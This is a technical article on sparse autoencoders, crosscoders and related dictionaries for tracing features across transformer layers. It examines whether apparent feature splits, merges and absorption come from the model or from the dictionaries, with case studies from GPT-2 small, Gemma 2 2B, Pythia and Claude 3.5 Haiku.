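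### Why removing the parent doesn't settle the matter

Researchers often test whether one latent contributes to another by ablating the first, which means subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. If ablating the "evidence" parent at layer t stops its children from activating at layer t+1, the model may appear to compute the children from the parent.

The children would stop activating under either explanation. Subtracting e from e + c leaves c, so the court child's activation falls to zero. If x(t) contained only e and the layer's attention adds c, ablation again leaves c, and the child is again inactive. An MLP neuron that detects the combination would stop firing for the same reason. The ablation shows only that the children depend on the "evidence" direction, which is true of almost any split worth studying.

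It is more informative to remove the legal context from the vector at the "evidence" token and leave the parent unchanged. The table shows the court child's activation at layer t+1 for three ways that vector could have become e + c.

| Where the legal context comes from | No intervention | Parent removed at layer t | Legal context removed at layer t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is present at layer t | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
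| Half is present, and attention adds half | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Attention adds all of it | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The intervention leaves the other token positions unchanged, so attention can still copy legal context from them. It also depends on finding the right direction for legal context, and removing that context only partly would make the layer's contribution look larger than it is.

### Residualized SAEs

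Another approach is to change how SAEs learn, so that adjacent dictionaries don't both describe the same inherited content. The residualized SAEs that Poduval and colleagues introduced in May 2026 train on the part of the later vector that an affine map from the earlier one can't predict:

r = x(t+1) − (A x(t) + b)

Poduval and colleagues fitted the matrix A and the vector b by least squares on 500,000 tokens, with a small penalty on large weights. They rebuilt the later vector by applying this map to the reconstruction of the earlier vector and adding the SAE's reconstruction of r.

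If the vector for "evidence" in court is e + c at both layers, the map predicts it and r is zero, so the later dictionary has nothing to split. Suppose instead that the vector is e at layer t for every use, and that attention then adds c to the half of uses that are in court. The best prediction is e + 0.5c, so r is 0.5c in court and −0.5c elsewhere. Since r doesn't contain e, the SAE can't form a composite of "evidence" and legal writing. It can still have a latent for legal context, which would describe what the layer added without making it look like a split of "evidence".

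Conjunctions show up less clearly in r, because the map can partly predict the MLP's new direction n from e and c. If each property occurs independently on half of all tokens, r contains n at a strength of 0.25 for court evidence, −0.25 for tokens with only one property, and 0.25 for tokens with neither. A latent that reads n from r would have the same value on court evidence as on tokens with neither property. The problem is smaller for rarer properties. If each occurs on 10% of tokens, the strengths are, in the same order, 0.81, −0.09 and 0.01, which is close to a clean signal for the combination.

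The main experiment used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 latents per dictionary and 40 to 320 of them active. The residualized SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the original vectors, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. Their latents were less redundant, since with 80 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its closest neighbor was 0.189 for residualized SAEs and 0.222 for ordinary ones.

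Poduval and colleagues then replaced the vectors at all four layers with reconstructions. When each SAE received the original vectors as input, residualized SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs at every level of sparsity. With 320 active latents, residualized SAEs gave a prediction loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. When errors at one layer carried over to the next, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, the single most useful latent of the residualized SAEs predicted labels for texts with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for that of the ordinary SAEs.

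Describing inherited content twice could cause spurious splits between layers, but these results don't show that residualizing removes them. The layers were six apart in Pythia and four to eight apart in Gemma, so the dictionaries can't isolate the effect of a single layer. Poduval and colleagues list tests for splitting and absorption of first-letter features among their evaluations but report no results for them.

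### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues train one multi-layer SAE on vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. All layers therefore share the same latents, dictionary width and number of active latents. If different latents activate on the same token at different layers, the cause must be a change in the vector.

Lawson and colleagues found that a latent was usually active at only one layer on a given token, although the layer differed between tokens. They had expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active, because the residual stream carries information forward.

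They measured this with the variance of the layers at which a latent fires, weighted by activation strength. For example, a latent that fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 when the tokens are pooled, and 0 on each token. In the models they measured, the pooled variance for individual latents was 54–88% of the variance over all latents and tokens. The variance within a single token was only around 1–10% of a latent's pooled variance.

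So the active latents change rapidly between layers even when one SAE is trained on all layers. The model isn't necessarily computing a new feature each time. A multi-layer SAE latent has the same direction at every layer, so if the model rotates a feature, one latent stops firing and another takes its place. The SAE also allowed only 32 active latents per vector in the main experiments, so a latent could stop firing just because others became stronger.

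To reduce the effect of rotation, Lawson and colleagues trained more SAEs on vectors first translated into the last layer's format, using an affine map for each layer. On individual tokens, the latents of these SAEs were somewhat more spread out across layers, but the overall pattern remained. They consider drift in how the model represents information a serious obstacle to following features through the model.

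*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* also uses a shared SAE, but adds a small router that chooses one layer's vector for each input. The same set of latents can therefore describe activations from different layers. However, the method normally encodes each input at only one layer, and testing for a split requires encoding the same token at two layers.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder shares latents between layers but gives each latent a separate direction at each one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define its activations as

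f = ReLU(E₁x(1) + E₂x(2) + … + E_L x(L) + b)

and rebuild the vector at each layer l as D_l f plus an offset, where E_l and D_l are separate encoder and decoder weights for that layer. A latent has one activation per token, which applies to all layers. The length of its decoder direction shows how strongly it contributes at each layer, and the direction can rotate from one layer to the next.

In an 18-layer model, most latents had a decoder vector that was longest at one layer and shorter at the layers before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many latents contributed substantially at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable than chance but drifted considerably, even across layers where the latent remained strong. This supports the concern that matching latents by direction, or running a later layer's encoder on an earlier layer's activations, will miss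 some features that persist.

A crosscoder can also hide refinement, because its encoder reads all layers at once. Suppose that e and c are perpendicular unit vectors, and that "evidence" is e at layer t in every text but becomes e + c at layer t+1 in legal writing. One latent can represent legal evidence, with direction e at layer t and e + c at layer t+1. The sparsity penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the summed lengths of its directions, which gives 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 for an activation of 1. Separate latents for "evidence" and legal writing would give 2 + 1 = 3. The penalty is therefore lower for the legal evidence latent, which appears to exist at layer t even though the vectors at that layer don't distinguish legal evidence from other evidence.

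Comparing the latents' directions can reveal this error. The latents for court evidence and other evidence both point along e at layer t, but at layer t+1 their cosine is only 0.71. If the distinction had already been present at layer t, their directions would differ there too. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids the problem because each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders of this kind, but only for the same four widely spaced layers as its longer width series.

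McDougall and colleagues started these crosscoders from latents of single-layer SAEs. Combining all the latents would have produced many copies of the same concept from different layers, so they skipped any latent that closely resembled one they had already chosen. The directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. The crosscoders may therefore inherit divisions from the single-layer SAEs, so agreement between the crosscoders and those SAEs is not independent evidence.

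Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on a single MLP. Its encoder read only the residual stream before the MLP, and its decoder reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: some mattered only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. Lindsey and colleagues call the output-only latents newly computed.

Newly computed latents were often more abstract than the latents that fed into them. One fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and each of its inputs fires on one of these words in certain contexts. This is a fairly convincing example of a merge, because a single crosscoder contains both the specific latents and the general one. But the evidence is anecdotal, and Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable example of a split.

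A "newly computed" latent is new only in the sense that the MLP writes it as output. The encoder's only input is the residual stream before the MLP, so anything that activates the latent was already readable there. Latents that mattered both before and after the MLP often had quite different directions in the two places, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features and change only their direction.

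### When a shared dictionary splits concepts by layer

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that a crosscoder latent with long decoder directions at many layers often doesn't represent a feature of all those layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models, then set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured the relative change in each latent's activation. A latent's score is the sum of its eight changes divided by the largest, and ranges from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally. For example, if zeroing one layer lowers the activation by 80%, another by 40% and the rest by nothing, the score is (0.8 + 0.4)/0.8 = 1.5.

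In the Pythia-410M crosscoder, the average score was about 2. Calculating it from the lengths of the decoder directions instead gave more than 7. Latents wrote to nearly all layers, but their activation came from only one or two.

Demou and colleagues trace this to the loss, which sums the layers' reconstruction errors and doesn't require a latent to mean the same thing at each layer. So a crosscoder could have one "evidence" latent that depends on layer t and another that depends on layer t+1. If the second were narrower, the result would look like depth-wise splitting inside a single dictionary.

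A low score doesn't prove that this has happened, though. If the residual stream carries "evidence" unchanged through eight layers, the encoder can read it from any one of them alone. The latent would then score 1 even though it represents a feature that all eight layers share.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds each latent's weights for the different layers from a small set of shared components. During training, it also hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% but still requires the SAE to reconstruct that layer. A latent that depends on one layer therefore fails whenever that layer is hidden. The average score roughly doubled, but only when Demou and colleagues used both changes. Reconstruction error was 25–50% lower than for standard crosscoders.

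The fmxcoder's latents for Gemma 2 2B also looked more meaningful. A language model classified 3,319 of them as representing a concept, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. A latent for US states and cities scored 6.9, while one for digits scored 1.0. Each result comes from a single training run, and Demou and colleagues warn that the language model sometimes fails to distinguish meaning from grammar.

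The random hiding favors latents that many layers support, so an fmxcoder may smooth over a distinction that the model adds at one layer and soon drops. A standard crosscoder may split a persistent concept by layer. It would be safer to use either one as a source of candidates for the tests on individual splits.

### Combining the results

Researchers can test a suspected merge by running the tests in the opposite direction. Suppose latents for "colour" and "color" at layer t appear to merge at layer t+1. Researchers can run the layer t SAE on the corrected vectors from layer t+1, look for the two spellings in a wider dictionary at layer t+1, and train a probe for the spelling there. If any of these methods separates the spellings, the model still has the distinction. If the probe works at layer t but fails at layer t+1, the layer has probably discarded it. The model may also have added a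 shared meaning while keeping both spellings. The average vectors for the two spellings then become more similar, but a probe can still separate them.

The table gives the conclusions for a split, assuming that the controls worked and that a probe at layer t+1 succeeds. It covers only whether the information was present. In any row, the layer may also have given the combination its own direction, which requires an interaction term at layer t+1 that is missing or much weaker at layer t. If removing that term changes the output, the model uses it.

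| Children separate the cases on corrected x(t) | Wide dictionary at layer t has the children | Probe at layer t | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | The distinction was already there, and the original dictionaries divided it differently |
| Yes | No | Succeeds | The distinction was already there, but the layer t dictionaries used their latents for other things |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | The distinction was already there, but the layer changed its direction or strength |
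| No | No | Succeeds | The distinction was readable but probably weak, and the layer may have strengthened it; the distance between the group averages can confirm this |
| No | No | Fails | The layer probably added the distinction or made it linearly readable; adding back only the attention output can help show which part was responsible |
| Yes in either column, or in both | | Fails | The results conflict, because a latent that separates the cases is itself a linear readout; the probe's training or the labels need checking |

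## Cases in which the two are easily confused

Researchers have published several examples of latents that seem to narrow, combine or change their subject between layers. Five of them, from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, show how hard it can be to tell whether the apparent change comes from the model or the dictionary.

### "Evidence" and "special" in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues identify each latent by its layer and number. The general "evidence" latent is 2/24349, and the one for evidence in court is 4/8314. In another pair, 5/16673 responds to "special" in several contexts, while 7/5871 responds to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. Both pairs came from groups of latents linked by necessity, which measures how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does.

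If the model refined these concepts between the dictionaries, layers 2 and 3 added legal context to "evidence", and layers 5 and 6 added the police context to "special". The context could also have been present earlier without the earlier dictionary capturing it. Each of these dictionaries describes the vector that enters its layer, so layers 0 and 1 have already run when 2/24349 fires, and five layers have run when 5/16673 fires. Attention in any of those layers could have brought in the context.

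"Special" also differs from "special" before any layer runs, because GPT-2's tokenizer gives the capitalized word its own token and embedding. A following word such as "Agent" can't affect latent 7/5871 at "Special", since GPT-2 can't attend to later positions. The latent must therefore rely on the capital letter, which the embedding already encodes, and on preceding words such as "FBI", which can affect it only through attention.

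The latents' directions are another clue. Within each group, latents at the same layer have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Suppose that two children at one layer point along e + ac and e + as, where e stands for "evidence", c for legal writing, s for scientific writing and a for the strength of the context. If e, c and s are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between the children is 1/(1 + a²), so a can be at most 0.58. Each child would then mostly represent the shared word. If one child instead pointed along e + c + n, where n is a full-strength new direction for court evidence, and the other along e + s, their cosine would be only 0.41, which is below the 0.75 minimum, though a small n remains possible.

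Balcells and colleagues ablated randomly sampled pairs of latents from adjacent layers and found that the average effect rose with the similarity of the pair. They report no ablation of the "evidence" or "special" latents, and such a test would not distinguish the two explanations, because silencing a parent would silence its children under either one. No published study appears to have run the layer 4 dictionary on layer 2 vectors or trained a probe for legal context on those vectors. The series of GPT-2 dictionaries with different widths covers only layer 8, so comparing widths at layer 2 or 5 would require new SAEs.

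They acknowledge that they "do not have a theory describing how feature specialization occurs" and propose comparing the decoder directions of the general and specific latents. If the part of 4/8314 that isn't "evidence" matches a latent for legal writing, 4/8314 is probably a composite. The comparison still wouldn't show at which layer the context was added, because the layer 2 dictionary can have a latent for legal writing that doesn't fire on the word "evidence".

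A mixed explanation fits best. Attention must have supplied the legal context at some layer, and the layer 4 dictionary probably combined it with the word in one latent. It is unknown whether the context arrived before or after layer 2, and there is no evidence that GPT-2 small has a separate concept of court evidence.

### Apparent logic gates in GPT-2 small

The approximate ANDs and ORs that Balcells and colleagues found are also easy to misread. In each example below, exactly two upstream latents have a necessity (for AND) or sufficiency (for OR) of at least 0.999 for the downstream latent. The table shortens the automatic labels.

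| Proposed gate | Upstream latents | Downstream latent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/9238: places in the Baltic region; 1/12192: place names, especially Estonia | 2/20513: Estonia |
| AND | 1/1411: animals, specifically sheep; 1/13700: the word "Lamb" | 2/1218: lamb |
| OR | 0/303: organizations with "Life" in their name; 0/7012: MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | 1/17435: "Life" |
| OR | 1/1208: current status or ongoing actions; 1/6032: current states or occurrences | 2/4672: "currently" |

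If two upstream latents each have a necessity of 0.999, both fire on at least 99.8% of the tokens where the downstream latent fires. An AND also requires the downstream latent to fire whenever both upstream latents do, which high necessity doesn't establish. For example, every mention of Estonia is also a mention of the Baltic region and of a place, so an Estonia latent has a high necessity with any latent that reliably detects either category.

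Suppose, for example, that the three latents fire on these numbers of tokens:

| | Estonia latent fires | Estonia latent doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Both upstream latents fire | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Only the Baltic latent fires | 0 | 2,000 |
| Only the place-name latent fires | 0 | 42,000 |

Both necessities are 1, but the Estonia latent fires on only 37.5% of the tokens where both upstream latents fire. The other 5,000 tokens might be mentions of Latvia and Lithuania. A layer could not identify Estonia just by combining "Baltic" with "place name".

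Even if the 5,000 were zero, one upstream latent might be enough by itself. The label of 1/12192 already mentions Estonia. If that latent fires on Estonia and little else, 2/20513 continues it, and the Baltic latent represents a broader category that includes Estonia. The same goes for lamb, because 1/13700 already responds to the word. Evidence for an AND would therefore have to include many tokens on which each upstream latent fires without the other and the downstream latent doesn't fire. A composite latent can also meet that condition, so the vectors would need an interaction term as well.

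The OR cases have the reverse problem. A sufficiency near 1 means that the downstream latent fires on nearly all of the upstream latent's tokens, but an OR also requires the upstream latents together to cover nearly all of the downstream latent's tokens. If the "Life" latent fires on 10,000 tokens, and its two upstream latents fire only on 2,000 and 500 of those tokens, both have a sufficiency of 1 but together cover at most a quarter of the 10,000.

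The two "Life" latents probably just represent two different tokens, and their labels describe where each token often appears. GPT-2 has one token for "Life" after a space and another for "Life" attached to other characters, as in "MetLife" and "Half-Life". The layer 0 dictionary describes the embedding and position before any layer has run, so its latents can't depend on whether "Life" is part of an organization's name.

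The single "Life" latent at layer 1 would then resemble the merge of "colour" and "color". Layer 0 may have added a shared direction to both tokens, or their embeddings may already have been similar enough for one latent to cover both. Measuring how similar the two tokens' average vectors are before and after layer 0 would show how much the layer contributed.

In the "currently" example, the labels can't all be accurate, because almost everything that activates either upstream latent also activates 2/4672, yet both upstream labels are broader than "currently". The upstream latents may respond only to forms of that word, or 2/4672 may respond to more than its label covers.

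The sampled ablations don't resolve these cases. Balcells and colleagues point out that if either of two upstream latents is enough to activate a downstream one, ablating them one at a time can show no effect even though both contribute. The measurements show nested firing, which is useful for finding related latents, but not that GPT-2 small computes an AND for Estonia or lamb. Of the two ORs, only "Life" can plausibly be interpreted as a merge.

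### First-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues studied a task with known answers, in which Gemma 2 2B was given a few example words with their first letters and had to supply the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's position and tested it on held-out words. They then found the latent whose encoder direction best matched each probe in each Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

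No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes. In dictionaries with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and a high L0 had the opposite effect.

To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a few latents. They counted a split when adding one latent raised the F1 score, which combines false positives and missed cases, by more than 0.03. In a layer 0 dictionary with an L0 of 105, a second latent raised the score for identifying tokens that start with L by about 0.08. Latent 7112 responds to those with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 to those with a capital L. Such splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

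The absorption example comes from a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 responds to most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead. It aligns about a fifth as well as latent 6510 with the probe for S but fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

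Ablating latent 1085, the latent for "short", greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relies on first-letter information that the dictionary assigns to this latent.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) defined the absorption rate as the share of words whose first letter a probe classifies correctly, but on which none of the latents for that letter fire and one other latent clearly takes over their role. The rate rose with width and sparsity but had no obvious pattern by layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, also found that absorption worsened with width in Gemma 2 2B, testing widths from about 16,000 to a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19.

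The original measure of absorption works only up to layer 17. After that, attention moves the letter information to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead measures how much of the probe's direction other latents supply when the main ones supply too little. This doesn't require ablation, so it could in principle be used at later layers.

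A change in absorption between layers could easily be mistaken for refinement. Suppose the "starts with S" latent covers 95% of the feature's energy (average squared activation) at one layer, but only 70% at the next, because latents for "short", "snake" and other words have absorbed the rest. If the later latent fires only where the earlier one did, and equally strongly, their activation cosine is √(0.70/0.95), or about 0.86. The general spelling feature seems to have split into features for individual words, although the model may represent first letters in exactly the same way at both layers.

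In the published dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues matched across layers, L0 drops sharply at layer 3 and rises again at layer 4. Some words could therefore split off from their letter latents at layer 3 and merge back at layer 4.

Partial absorption could also make a small change in a feature's strength between layers look like the loss of the feature. In one artificial dataset, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature. When parent and child were both present at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of stopping completely. At a parent strength of 0.9, it fired at 0.12. If the latent's maximum is about 1, the 20% cutoff that Balcells and colleagues used would count it as active in the first case and inactive in the second.

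Some refinement by the model is still plausible. Tokens don't come with a list of their letters, so the model has to learn how each is spelled, and early layers may make that information easier to read. Probes that improve from one layer to the next would be evidence of this. But whether a token starts with a capital or lowercase letter depends only on the token, so a split between L and l doesn't show that a layer introduced the distinction.

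Of the five cases, this one has the strongest evidence for the dictionary explanation. The probes and ablations show absorption within a single layer, and the rate depends on the dictionary's width and L0. Chanin and colleagues also found that editing latents changed the predicted letter more effectively with narrower dictionaries, which fits the idea that letter latents in wide dictionaries cover fewer of the words that start with their letter. However, they didn't trace individual letter latents from layer to layer. Absorption rates also differ widely between letters, so the reported averages can't rule out a real change between layers for a particular letter.

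### Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

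Ten of the 10 million latents in a crosscoder represent the number of characters so far. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges. Usually two are active at once. The ten latents tile a smooth curve formed by the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150, and this curve lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

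In principle, the number of tiles could depend entirely on the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that SAEs trained on an artificial circle could slightly lower their loss by using more tiles, each active less often. They warn that a dictionary might do this and learn fewer of the rarer features as a result.

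This didn't happen for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues found tiles with very similar ranges in dictionaries of three different sizes, so they consider this way of dividing the curve "canonical" in some sense. They suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor for the tiles. Another reason may be that each additional tile helps less. The result covers one quantity in one model, and it comes from crosscoders rather than separately trained SAEs.

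Other work attributes more of the splitting to the dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also found latents that each respond to a small region of a curve or surface, but the regions depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs tended to separate points by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty used linear boundaries. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested dictionaries whose units each span several dimensions. A single unit could recover a curve that ordinary SAEs break into fragments, but features still split across units even when the data had no correlations.

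The Claude dictionaries have some splitting too. Three latents fire about 20 to 45 characters into a line. One does so at every line width, another fires more on long lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line. The last two combine the character count with information about line width, so they could be composites.

The layers also change the curve itself, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on latents. Five attention heads in layer 0 each write roughly along a single line, and their outputs add up to a curve. Their combined estimate of the character count has an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. With 11 heads from the first two layers, the R² rises to 0.97. The heads in layer 1 use the first estimate as part of their input and make it more precise.

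Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by training probes for individual counts after each of layers 0 to 3. With each layer, the similarity between the probes' directions fell more quickly as the difference between their counts grew, so Claude was making nearby counts easier to distinguish. When they replaced the vectors for one count with those for another, Claude changed its line break predictions, which shows that it uses this information.

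If a model represents character counts more distinctly at one layer than at the layer before, a feature could split between SAEs trained separately on the two layers. Suppose that the vectors for 30 and 40 characters have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 at the first layer and 0.7 at the second. If the two counts are equally common, a single latent along their average direction leaves a mean squared error of 0.05 at the first layer and 0.15 at the second. Using a separate latent for each count would therefore remove three times as much error at the second layer. The change between layers would have caused the split, but the dictionary would still determine which counts each latent covers.

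A later step looks more like a concept splitting. About a third of the way through the model, boundary latents fire near the end of a line regardless of the next word. Later in the model, some latents fire when the next word won't fit and make a line break more likely, while others fire when it just fits and make a break less likely.

The new information is the length of the next word. In one prompt, the strongest inputs to a latent that predicts a line break were a boundary latent and a latent for outputting "aluminum". Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so a single linear threshold can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given a random position that should have a line break and one that shouldn't, this linear method ranked the first higher 91% of the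 time.

This is another mixed case. The model adds information that the boundary latents lack, and the later latents could get their selectivity from thresholds on a plain sum. Gurnee and colleagues think the full decision involves more than this threshold, partly because words can consist of several tokens.

Labels would be a poor guide for telling the two apart. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks until Gurnee and colleagues tested them on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found that automatic labels often miss what a latent does in counting.

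The probes and interventions are strong evidence that Claude's early layers refine the count. The number of latents that tile the curve is a poor measure of this refinement, because ten latents can describe a blurry curve as well as a sharp one.

### A particle physics latent in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues joined their nearest-direction matches into chains, which they call flow graphs. In one example, they trace latent 14548 at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B back to the first layer. This latent responds to particle physics and the Standard Model. They describe a shift from experiments and measurements in early layers to theory in later ones. The table gives shortened labels for some of the residual stream latents in the chain.

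| Layer | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 2 | Numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | Particle physics and particle interactions |
| 6 | Dark matter detection and experimental setups |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 16 | Metrics from particle physics experiments |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
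| 19 | Particle physics measurements and results |
| 22 | Particle physics and theoretical frameworks |
| 24 | Particle physics and Standard Model parameters |
| 25 | Particle physics measurements and the Standard Model |

Laptev and colleagues identify two layers where an MLP seems to have changed the meaning. At layer 7, the chain's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its predecessor in the residual stream. At layer 17, the similarities are 0.79 with an MLP latent for gauge theories and 0.48 with the predecessor. They classify both as existing features that the MLP processed.

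The links to the predecessors are too weak to establish this. A cosine of 0.30 means that the predecessor's direction accounts for only 9% of the squared length of the new one, and 0.48 means 23%. When Laptev and colleagues built flow graphs for steering the model toward a topic, they cut the graph wherever the cosine fell below 0.5. The same rule would cut the particle physics graph before layers 7 and 17, the two points where the feature's meaning is supposed to change.

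The chain may connect several different latents instead of following one feature. A latent may have little in common with its nearest predecessor, which may be how the chain reaches family relationships at layer 0. The dictionaries can also have latents for theory and experiment at the same layer. Layer 18, for example, has a latent for theoretical frameworks as well as the particle physics latent in the chain. A chain with one latent per layer can switch between such latents without any change in the model. It also doesn't show a split, because it doesn't follow several children of the same parent.

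The labels also don't shift steadily from experiment to theory. Particle physics appears at layer 4, and measurements return at layers 19 and 25. Between layers 7 and 17, where Laptev and colleagues report high similarity between successive latents, some changes in wording may come from the automatic labeling alone.

The deactivation experiments tested whether such links are causal. Laptev and colleagues sampled active latents on random tokens from 35 web texts, at layers 6, 12 and 18. They removed each latent's matched predecessor from the residual stream, MLP output or attention output and checked whether the latent still fired. They compared four ways of choosing what to remove across 13,106 active latents. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so similarity of direction helps identify causes.

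Removing one predecessor had less effect when a latent had others. In most of these cases, the latent stopped firing only when all of its matched predecessors were removed. Sometimes it kept firing even then, which Laptev and colleagues take as a sign that their matching misses some causes.

These results support the links in general more than they support the account of particle physics. The samples came from layers 6, 12 and 18, so they didn't include the steps into layers 7 and 17. As with the "evidence" parent, removing a residual stream predecessor can't show that a layer changed anything. Removing an MLP predecessor is more informative because it shows that the MLP helped activate the latent on that token, but the MLP might have strengthened existing content instead of adding something new.

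In a separate steering experiment, Laptev and colleagues started with ten physics-related latents, including 24/14548, and used flow graphs to find related latents at other layers. They then weakened these latents while the model continued a sentence about problems in theoretical physics. Weakening latents from several layers suppressed scientific concepts better than weakening only the original ten.

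That makes it likely that the graphs contain latents relevant to physics, but it doesn't distinguish experiment from theory. The language model that rated the texts also scored them for research methods and experiments, so the same setup could test whether early latents in the graph mainly affect discussion of experiments and later ones mainly affect discussion of theory.

Another graph offers some support for the idea that latents inherit meaning from their predecessors. Earlier work had found that strongly activating a layer 12 latent for London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues traced this latent back to earlier ones related to fashion. The steering result suggests that the London direction carries some of that meaning. However, the latent may respond to both London and fashion, even though its label mentions only London.

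For particle physics, the high similarities make it likely that the MLPs at layers 7 and 17 wrote much of what the chain's latents represent there. To test whether these MLPs turned a concept about experiments into one about theory, researchers would need to run the layer 7 and layer 17 dictionaries on the vectors from before each MLP, and to compare the latents on texts about experiments and texts about theory.
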